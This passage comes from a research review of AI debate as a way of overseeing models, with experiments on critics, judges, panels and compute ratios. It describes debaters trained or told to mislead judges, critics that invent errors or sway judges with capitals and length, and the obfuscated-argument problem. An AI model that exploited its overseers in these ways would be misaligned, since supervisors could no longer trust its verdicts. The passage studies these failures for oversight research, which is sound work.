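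They also told the critic to attack correct solutions and defend wrong ones, so that the judge would reach the wrong verdict. They tested this only with the weakened judge and a proposer also told to mislead. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted them. Training didn't correct this because the critic gains reward by attacking a correct solution. It loses reward by defending a wrong one, so training works against that half of the instruction. Accuracy still reached roughly its usual peak, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

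Instructing a model to mislead is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop as easily. The researchers left that case for later work.

### Recognising the truth and convincing the judge of it

In the main runs, the critic's reward stopped improving fairly early. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability to spot errors, the researchers trained it separately with the known answers. The solutions came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stayed fixed during this training.

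Kenton et al. tried two rewards for the critic. The critic received the first for classifying each solution correctly, as if it were the judge. It received the second when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading the critique. A critic trained with the second reward should support correct solutions and refute wrong ones.

The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, including on validation questions, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The researchers suggested that the judge may have been too noisy for the critic to learn much from, or too resistant to changing its first assessment.

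A stubborn judge can waste most of a critic's knowledge. Suppose the judge alone is right about 75% of solutions and the critic is right about 90%, with independent mistakes. They disagree about 30% of the solutions, and the critic is right about 22.5% and wrong about 7.5%. If the judge gives way in a share s of these disagreements, its accuracy is

75% + s × (22.5% − 7.5%) = 75% + 15% × s.

If the critic persuades the judge a fifth of the time, it adds only 3 percentage points. If it then becomes twice as persuasive, it adds another 3 points.

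Noise in the judge's votes would slow the critic's learning further. When the judge is undecided, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. A clearer explanation that raises the chance of a correct verdict by 5 points is therefore hard to distinguish from luck in a few debates.

Neither explanation is enough by itself. An ordinary critic, rewarded only for rejections, learned from the same kind of noisy votes, yet it improved during the first quarter of training. In the preliminary runs, critics without a word limit won on almost every question, which could not have happened if the judge never changed its verdict.

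The direction of the reward may explain more. Suppose a critic finds a phrase that makes the judge 10 percentage points more likely to reject any solution, and that 30% of solutions are wrong. An ordinary critic, rewarded for rejections, gains 10 points by using the phrase every time. A critic rewarded for correct verdicts would lose an average of 4 points by doing the same, because it would gain 10 on wrong solutions and lose 10 on correct ones. If it used the phrase only on solutions it considered wrong, and correctly classified 90% of the wrong solutions and 90% of the correct ones, its average gain would be 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 10, or 2 points.

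A critic that ignores whether the solution is correct therefore gains five times as much from the same trick. A truthful critic can also look for phrases that make the judge accept correct solutions, but it gains less if the judge already accepts most of them. To improve much, the truthful critic needs arguments that work better when they are true, and a judge that can tell true arguments from false ones.

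The experiment therefore suggests that honest persuasion was difficult mainly because of the step between critic and judge. Making the critic better at finding errors would not remove this difficulty. The experiment does not measure whether lying would have been easier, since the two rewards were for different tasks and neither is directly comparable with the rewards in the main experiment. A fairer comparison would train another critic on the same solutions and reward it for false verdicts.

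Honest critiques may have been harder to make because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. A critic who finds a mistake in one step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, because a faulty argument can still reach the right number. The judge may then have to solve the whole problem. Debate is supposed to let the judge check only one small point, so part of its advantage is lost.

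### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every question. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They now expect that players trained by debate will by default learn to exploit the judge, unless the rules restrict the players or the judge is strong enough to resist.

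Part of Kenton et al.'s reasoning is that the critic sees the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack, whereas the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack in advance. The judge also tended to favour longer arguments, which gave the critic an easy way to win.

Another experiment suggests why training finds such weaknesses so easily. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training questions, the proposer trained on known answers did much better on those questions than on new ones. The gap in reward was smaller for proposers trained on the judge's votes. This may be because a method of pleasing the judge can work on nearly any question, while a piece of mathematics helps only with questions that need it. Learning to exploit the judge would then be easier than learning to be right, and even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model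 a trick it uses everywhere.

The word limit prevented one such trick but not others. Critics still used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution, especially when they were allowed 150 words. At that length they sometimes dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. It may also have helped that the judge was told to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic had to look for flaws even in correct solutions.

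A limit of 50 to 150 words is enough for many honest objections in competition mathematics. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that at that bound a cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three. The judge tried several ways to find the true minimum and did not succeed, but rejected the solution because the objection was sound.

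Other errors take longer to explain. A critic may need to show why a plausible lemma fails, work through a counterexample and connect it to the final answer. A word limit forces it to leave out part of this explanation, so the judge may dismiss a correct objection as unsupported. A false objection can be as short as "this step is unjustified", so a limit can disadvantage the honest critic more than the dishonest one. The researchers accept that the limits may keep substantive criticism out of the debate and let subtle errors through.

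Peak accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, so there is little sign of this problem within the range tested. But that comparison rests on about one run per limit, and the unrestricted critic was too manipulative to show what a longer honest critique could have achieved. The problem could be much worse on tasks where a single attempt by an AI agent runs to millions of tokens, because a critic with 150 words could hardly describe where the mistake was, let alone prove it.

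### The added cost of training

Debate reached its peak later than training without a critic. To keep the two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, because the rest trained the critic. If progress were proportional to both the learning rate and the share of the batch, the proposer would need about eight times as many training steps to learn the same amount. This is a crude estimate rather than a measurement, but it shows that the slowdown could be large. Adding a rebuttal reduces the share of training used for solutions to a third.

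The critic must also generate private reasoning and a critique for each solution before the judge can vote. Using one set of weights for both roles saves memory, but what the model learns as a critic can interfere with what it learns as a proposer. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory. The extra computation and memory are needed only during training, since the finished model answers without a critic.

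Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic for this reason. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and say that only the proposer's first answer has to be correct and aligned. They were still disappointed by how the critic argued. A critic that wins by using capital letters isn't looking for errors, so the proposer gets no useful feedback from it.

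### Comparison with the MATH experiment

Wells and colleagues also used a trained critic and a fixed judge, but they saw the judge's verdicts deteriorate sharply.

| | MATH experiment | Word-limited critic |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Two hardest levels of MATH, which the debaters had largely mastered | AIME-like problems, on which the debaters started slightly below 66% |
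| Limit on private reasoning | 768 tokens | None |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose throughout | Rose, then fell |
| Judge's verdicts in debate | Fell sharply with the Llama judge in four-turn debates | Stable for much longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the questions. Their proposer had new mathematics to learn, and their critic had to learn to criticise it. On MATH, there was less to gain from better mathematics and more from persuasion.

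The judges also differed. Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the competition problems itself and reasoned through the objections, while emotive language often swayed the Llama judge. However, this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Flash Lite also failed when the critic had no word limit.

Wells and colleagues gave the debaters little room to think but allowed the critic about 550 words per speech, several times the limit Kenton and colleagues set. Kenton and colleagues did the opposite, putting no limit on the critic's thinking but keeping its critiques short. This gives the critic a better chance of finding a real error and less space to overwhelm the judge with false ones.

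The longer format on MATH also gave the critic a second speech, which Kenton and colleagues did not test. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the word limit, but repeating the MATH runs with 100-word critiques and unlimited private reasoning would test it directly.

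## Judges with prior beliefs or limited means of checking (2025–2026)

In the reinforcement-learning experiments on mathematics, debaters found weak judges easier to manipulate than strong ones. Most other studies of judges kept the debaters fixed and varied the judge's beliefs, means of checking or capability, so they don't show how results change as debaters get stronger. Only *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the debaters as well.

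### People who begin with a false belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether a debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In the true statement, the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to choose the false statement.

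Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, each defending one of the two statements in at most 100 words per turn. The debates used no hidden text and no program to verify quotations. Each judge first stated a belief about the general topic, then chose one of the statements and gave a confidence level. This choice serves as the baseline without help. After reading the debate, the judge chose again.

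The experiments with people produced 507 decisions, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Of the 54 people who first chose the false statement, 19 switched to the true one, while only 4 of the remaining 38 switched to the false one. Random second guesses would have split the switches much more evenly. With 92 people, the final accuracy is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, so it is weaker evidence than the change.

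Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who held the true belief about the topic, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who held the false belief. The second group gained more but had more room to improve, and it was still wrong more often than right after the debate. Neither change was significant on its own.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a debate protocol designed for a human judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, when no one knows which ones. A widespread false belief could make that fraction large for a whole topic, as it did here.

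Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people who questioned a single model. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Final accuracy was only 8.9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a standard error of about 7.6, so the evidence that debate improved people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

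In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% in the main condition. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, so the benefit could also have been much smaller.

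The researchers also grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges are each right with probability a and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

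3a² − 2a³.

This is 65% when a is 60%, but only 41% when a is 44%. A larger jury therefore helps only if the debate leaves most of its members believing the truth. In groups where most people started with the false belief, the majority verdict after the debate was right 41.7% of the time. Discussion after the debate made people more confident but barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

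### Model judges

Eight language models judged the same debates. This table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
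| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the model also declined with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so a good debate could help them only a little, while a persuasive false argument could mislead them on many questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

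The three small open models favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the honest debater's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Showing each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did in the 2024 tournament, makes the comparison fair but doesn't make such a judge better at weighing arguments.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to benefit, and the small models were too weak to follow them. But GPT-5.2 improved, even though it is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and should have been at least as close to the debaters. People improved too, although the researchers consider them furthest from the debaters. The researchers did not vary the gap independently of other differences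 between the judges, and they call their interpretation tentative.

To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers also instructed each judge model to hold either the true or the false belief about a topic. Debate seemed to entrench the assigned belief in Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed in the same directions, but by more. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with either belief, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false one.

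These results are weaker evidence about prejudice than the human ones. The researchers instructed the judge to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments, as the researchers acknowledge.

### When the correct judge is outnumbered

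Carro et al. also had model judges discuss each debate in panels of three or seven before giving a final answer. They assigned the true belief to some judges and the false belief to the rest, so that one belief had one more judge than the other. In uniform panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. In diverse panels, they drew judges at random from five models and gave them different demographic descriptions.

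The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion.

| Panel | Minority with the true belief abandons the correct answer | Minority with the false belief adopts the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

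In uniform panels, correct minorities switched to a wrong answer more often than incorrect minorities switched to the right one, even though the correct minorities reported more confidence. This difference was not significant in three-judge panels (corrected p = 0.55). Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, but it was significant only with seven judges.

Much of this is conformity. In uniform three-judge panels, 25.1% of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Conformity alone would make correct and incorrect minorities change their answers equally often, so Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive. That could challenge the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also suggest that judges given the false belief may have followed their instructions more firmly.

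The second explanation is at least as plausible, and it may also account for the diverse panels. Before the debate, judges in diverse seven-judge panels were right 61.3% of the time, against 50.5% in uniform ones, so more of those given the false belief were already choosing the true statement. A majority given the false belief could therefore include judges who were ready to side with a correct minority. Either way, the judges were discussing a finished debate, with unequal numbers on each side, whereas the conjecture is about evenly matched debaters.

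Discussion raised accuracy in diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The change in uniform ones, from 50.9% to 48.1%, was not significant. Requiring uniform three-judge panels to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy. Several copies of one model share most of their mistakes, so they offer little protection against a debater who has learned to exploit one of them. The diverse panels differed in both models and personas, so it is unclear which helped.

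### Controversial claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 with sceptical views from 650 candidates. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical ones.

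Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could question the models. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant and could cite reference sources in both formats. The participants completed 448 sessions of each kind and recorded an answer before and after each one.

| Judges' prior belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Gap in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
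| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped judges with mainstream views most, making them 15.2 points more accurate than consultancy did. Most of that gap comes from how badly those judges did with a consultant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The 4.7-point gap for sceptical judges was not significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the two groups in how much debate helped (p = 0.13).

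The results suggest why consultancy affected the groups differently. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it in 85 of 119 sessions (71%), and sceptical judges in 59 of 111 (53%). When the consultant was right, the two groups agreed with it about equally often (86% and 82%). The sceptics also seem to have been more cautious about a model's false claims. An opponent helps most when the judge would otherwise believe the only speaker, which fits the earlier finding that trusting judges do worst in consultancy.

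Debate also gave judges a better sense of how much they knew. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Judges did worse after consultancy than if they had always reported 50% confidence, which would score 0.25.

However, the experiment is a weaker test of overcoming false beliefs than its subject suggests. Mainstream and sceptical judges began almost equally accurate, so a person's general view of COVID-19 was a weak predictor of whether they would get a particular claim right. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, by contrast, people with true and false beliefs started more than 40 percentage points apart.

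Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims while playing the part of each participant. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't, so being able to tailor arguments to the judge gave the dishonest side no measurable help. However, the debaters were only instructed to adapt, not trained to find out what works on a particular kind of judge.

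### A judge with a few questions to ask

Judges with no strong beliefs can still go wrong if they can check only a little of what they hear. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a 2026 post, describes an experiment on this problem. Its author had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, so that no judge could know the answers from training. The author then wrote 106 questions that each required combining several facts, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to another's.

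Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B could read the description and defended opposite answers for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or Llama 3 8B, could not read the description, but it could ask a limited number of questions to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The judge asked whether the description supported an assertion, and the oracle replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

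| Questions allowed | Accuracy of 70B judge | Accuracy of 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 100% | Not tested |

A few questions made both judges less accurate, and more questions restored some of the accuracy. Only the 70B judge shows the full U-shaped curve, and its last point, at 20 questions, comes from 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others. It made no errors in those 39 debates, but it would have had about a 12% chance of doing so even if its error rate had still been 5.3%, as it was at 5 questions. The initial fall in accuracy is therefore much better established than the full recovery.

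The author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, and the oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and then trusted that debater's whole case.

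In both mistakes, the judge gives a single check too much weight, which can produce a U-shaped curve of accuracy against the number of checks. Suppose the oracle confirms 90% of the honest debater's claims and 60% of the dishonest debater's. The judge checks equally many claims from each side and picks the side with more confirmations. If they tie, or if there are no checks, it relies on the arguments, which lead it to the right answer 98% of the time. With one check per side, the dishonest debater gets more confirmations in 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, of debates, and overall accuracy falls to about 93%. With ten checks per side, accuracy returns to about 97%, because chance matters less in a larger sample. The judge would have done best to treat one or two checks as weak evidence and keep relying mainly on the arguments.

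This result is compatible with the benefit of verified quotations on QuALITY, where a program checked every quotation word for word. Here, the judge chose a few claims to check, and the oracle had to interpret each claim and the text. A judge that chose more relevant claims, or an oracle that made fewer mistakes, might avoid the initial fall. The author regards the oracle's mistakes as partly a flaw in the experiment, but expects people to misuse fact-checks in similar ways.

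The judge may have reached 98.1% accuracy without any questions, despite knowing nothing about these worlds, because the dishonest debater rarely fabricated evidence. In a published example, it accepted that iron output had overtaken earlier bronze output and called the fact misleading instead of inventing rival figures. A debater more willing to fabricate evidence would probably make unaided judges less accurate and checking more valuable, so the curve might look different with stronger or more deceptive debaters.

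### Widening the gap between debater and judge

Engels and colleagues tested each of 13 models as a debater and as a judge. Two debaters took opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge won if it chose the correct side. The researchers fitted separate Elo ratings for debating and judging, then compared them with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, a rough measure of general ability based on people's votes on chatbots' answers.

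On TruthfulQA, judging ratings rose with general ability, while debating ratings stayed flat. The results on QuALITY and PrOntoQA were similar, and on BoolQ both ratings were mostly flat. Widening the ability gap between debaters and judge therefore led to more mistakes when a weaker judge heard the same debaters, but had no noticeable effect on accuracy when the same judge heard stronger debaters.

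The flat line for debaters suggests that the honest and dishonest sides gained about equally as debaters became stronger. A debating rating here measures how often a model's debates mislead the judge, not how often the model beats other debaters. The line would therefore fall if stronger debaters made judges more accurate, as Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY, and rise if they made judges less accurate. But each dataset supplied only 20 questions, too few to rule out the modest slopes that earlier experiments had found.

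It is also unclear why accuracy rises with the judge's capability. More capable models are more likely to know the answers to questions about common misconceptions, or to solve a logic problem themselves. Without each judge's accuracy when answering alone for comparison, the improvement can't be attributed to better use of the debate.

Engels et al. then used the fitted lines to estimate how well debate would work in nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed 52% of the time. For a debater 400 rating points above the first judge, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success with the best number of steps.

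The estimate implies almost no benefit from debate at that distance, because a judge that picks a side at random in a single debate is right 50% of the time. It is far higher than the estimates for three other oversight games, which ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%, but a random player almost never wins those games. The debate estimate is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart.

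## What equal-budget debates say about relative cost, and the problem of obfuscated arguments

Most of these experiments gave the honest and dishonest debaters the same budget. Their results show which side wins more often, but not how much more compute the losing side would need to win half the debates. The conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie is partly a claim about that extra compute. If the honest side wins 76% of debates, the dishonest side might catch up by doubling its samples, or it might never catch up.

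### The break-even ratio

The break-even ratio is the dishonest side's compute divided by the honest side's when each wins half the debates. A ratio above 1 means the dishonest side needs more compute to do equally well.

Let A be the honest side's lead in Elo points at equal budgets, and suppose each doubling of the dishonest side's samples raises its rating by g points. It then needs A/g doublings to draw level, so

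break-even ratio = 2^(A/g).

If the honest side leads by 200 points and each doubling of samples adds 50 points, the dishonest side needs four doublings, or 16 times as many samples, to catch up. This multiple depends heavily on the gain per doubling.

| Points gained per doubling | Samples needed to cancel a 200-point lead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4 times as many |
| 50 | 16 times as many |
| 20 | 1,024 times as many |
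| 10 | About a million times as many |

In all four cases the judge is 76% accurate at equal budgets, so accuracy alone can't tell them apart.

The ratio can also change as both budgets grow. Suppose the dishonest side gains 50 points per doubling and the honest side only 30. The honest side's lead shrinks by 20 points each time both budgets double. After five doublings, the lead has fallen from 200 points to 100 and the break-even ratio from 16 to 4. After ten doublings, when each side is using 1,024 times its original budget, the lead is gone. If the honest side gained 70 points per doubling, the lead would be 300 points after five doublings and the ratio would be 64. As long as g stays roughly constant, an experiment that raises both budgets together can therefore show whether the ratio is rising or falling, but not its value.

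Self-play training gives both sides the same model and the same budget, so the honest side only needs a ratio above 1. A higher ratio provides a margin of safety, because one side may have more to explain within the same word limit, or the model may be better at one of the two roles. In Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiments on QuALITY, judge accuracy fell sharply when the dishonest debater was the stronger one.

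### Matches with unequal samples

Khan and colleagues' QuALITY tournament included 13 matches in which a model debated itself with a different number of samples. The win rates below are for the version with more samples, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The Elo formula converts each win rate into points gained per doubling of the number of samples.

| Debater | Samples | Win rate | Points per doubling |
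|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 against 1 | 58.3% | 58 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62.1% | 43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 2 | 57.9% | 55 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8 against 2 | 61.7% | 41 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8 against 4 | 55.6% | 39 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 53 |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 35 |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 20 |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 8 | 54.6% | 32 |
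| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 8 | 50.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 8 | 50.9% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5% | −3 |

Each match covered 582 debates, so the standard error is about 15 points for a match across one doubling and about 4 points per doubling for the match across four doublings. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained roughly 50 points per doubling, Claude 2.1 gained 20 to 35, and GPT-4-Turbo gained almost nothing beyond eight samples.

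Each win rate averages two kinds of debate, so these numbers are not yet break-even ratios. The debater with more samples argued for the correct answer in half of the debates and the incorrect answer in the rest. Only the latter show what extra samples do for the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues fitted their ratings to 80 win rates, apparently two for each of the 40 matches, but their published table gives one averaged figure per match and judge.

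The average is still informative in one case. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 samples beat its one-sample version 77.4% of the time. Even if it won every debate in which it had the correct answer, it must have won at least

2 × 77.4% − 100% = 54.8%

of the debates in which it had the incorrect one. So a dishonest side with 16 times the samples was ahead, and the break-even ratio for this model and this judge was below 16. The true figure is probably well below that, since the stronger version is unlikely to have won every debate on the correct side.

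In GPT-4-Turbo's self-play debates at best-of-16, by contrast, the judge was 76% accurate, which corresponds to an honest lead of about 200 rating points. Extra samples helped GPT-4-Turbo so little that a dishonest copy could not have closed that gap by drawing more arguments in this range. Switching to a better model could have closed it, because the gap in overall rating between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo was about as large. A break-even ratio measured in samples therefore applies to only one way of using compute, and a debater with a lot of compute would look for others.

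The benefit of extra samples also depended on the judge. With sixteen samples instead of one, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 214 points when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 171 when Claude 2.1 judged and 102 when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The gain may have been largest with GPT-4-Turbo partly because that model had also selected the arguments.

Arcadia Alignment varied the number of proposer and critic samples separately in 2026, but this doesn't give a break-even ratio either. Its critic attacked both correct and incorrect solutions, so a larger critic budget strengthened the honest side when the solution was incorrect and the dishonest side when it was correct.

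### Searching for pixels

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues included a small experiment in which the players' search effort was an explicit number. It used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Both players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of four or six. The judge was an image classifier that received only those pixels and picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, and could not misreport them.

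When the pixels were random, the classifier recognised 48.2% of digits from four pixels and 59.4% from six. In debates, the honest player won 85.2% of the time with four and 88.9% with six. (The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the classifier working alone had ten digits to choose from.)

To choose each pixel, a player tried out 10,000 continuations of the game using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. Irving and colleagues kept this number the same for both players throughout, so the experiment gives no break-even ratio. They did give the liar an advantage by playing a separate set of games for each of the nine false digits and counting the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. This resembles best-of-9 selection of the lie, and the honest player has no equivalent because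 there is only one true digit.

Changing the rules had a larger effect. In another version, the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong answer. The honest player's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. These drops equal about 175 and 235 Elo points, comparable to what GPT-3.5-Turbo gained from 16 times the samples, so making the liar commit to an answer in advance can help the honest side as much as a much larger budget.

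Researchers later replayed the game on six sets of images, this time varying each side's strength separately. The first player named a class, such as a digit or a type of clothing, and an adversary tried to lower the judge's confidence in it. Together they revealed four of the image's 36 cells. The researchers weakened a player by ranking its possible moves and making it choose at random among the best k, a method called quantilisation. With k = 1 the player is perfect, and with a large k it plays almost at random.

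A stronger adversary made the first player's named class slightly more accurate on all six sets when each player moved once, and on five of the six when each moved twice. But the judge's own guess from the revealed cells became less accurate as the adversary got stronger, and more accurate as the first player got stronger. When both players improved together, the accuracy of the named class changed little, ending between 4.0 percentage points below and 1.8 points above its level under random play. With no adversary, it fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points.

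These results compare players of unequal strength, but they don't measure relative cost. The first player named whichever class would score best, which was usually the true one, so neither player had to lie. The value of k also determines how randomly a player chooses, not how much compute it uses, because even the weak players ranked their moves with a perfect model of the rest of the game. The benefit of the adversary also depended on the judge. After the researchers trained the judge on the game itself, debate was no longer clearly better than letting the first player choose all the cells.

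### Three costs in one ratio

A debater who wants to defeat a falsehood may have to spend compute on finding out what is true, finding the flaw in the opponent's case, and conveying that flaw to the judge. A break-even ratio combines these three amounts, which can differ greatly on the same question.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which it takes little work to show the judge who is right, but much more to find the answer. Two players debate how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob says the second count is wrong, Alice splits that range again, and after about seven splits they reach a single number, perhaps 91, that Alice has counted as prime. The judge only has to see that 91 is 7 × 13.

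The debate stays short even for enormous ranges, because each split halves what is left. Alice can invent plausible counts with almost no computation, but Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half contains the false count. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits, or about 2^100 steps when n is 200.

Showing the judge what a debater knows can also be the hard part. In their image debates, the liar succeeded mostly by claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The honest player could see the blank space where part of an 8 should have been, but the rules did not let it reveal blank pixels. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a computation may have a short form that another AI could judge, while the form a person could judge is too long for the AI to produce.

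Debaters can use extra compute to find the correct answer, to find flaws in the opposing case, or to present their arguments more convincingly, and experiments differ in which of these they support. Assigned-answer debates remove most of the first task, since the experimenter gives one side the correct answer. Best-of-N sampling on QuALITY therefore helps with a mixture of the other two. The chosen argument may contain a better objection or may just be better written, and the scorer's rating does not distinguish them. In the image debates, the players already know the digit, so they search only for pixels that will convince the judge. Arcadia Alignment's longer thinking budget went mainly to finding the truth, while its extra critiques went to finding flaws and presenting them. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained with known answers come closest to separating the tasks. They learned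 to recognise wrong solutions more readily than they learned to convince the judge.

A favourable result on one task is weak evidence of how much effort the honest side needs, relative to the dishonest side, on a task where the main difficulty is different. A program that fails on a simple input is easy to expose once somebody finds the input, while a subtle mistake in a legal or scientific argument may be obvious to an expert and still take pages to explain.

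### How a flaw can be impossible to find

In the prime-counting example, Bob can't tell that the total is false without doing the work. A more troubling case is when the honest debater knows the claim is false but can't say what is wrong with the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020).

1. The dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a long argument that contains very few faulty steps.
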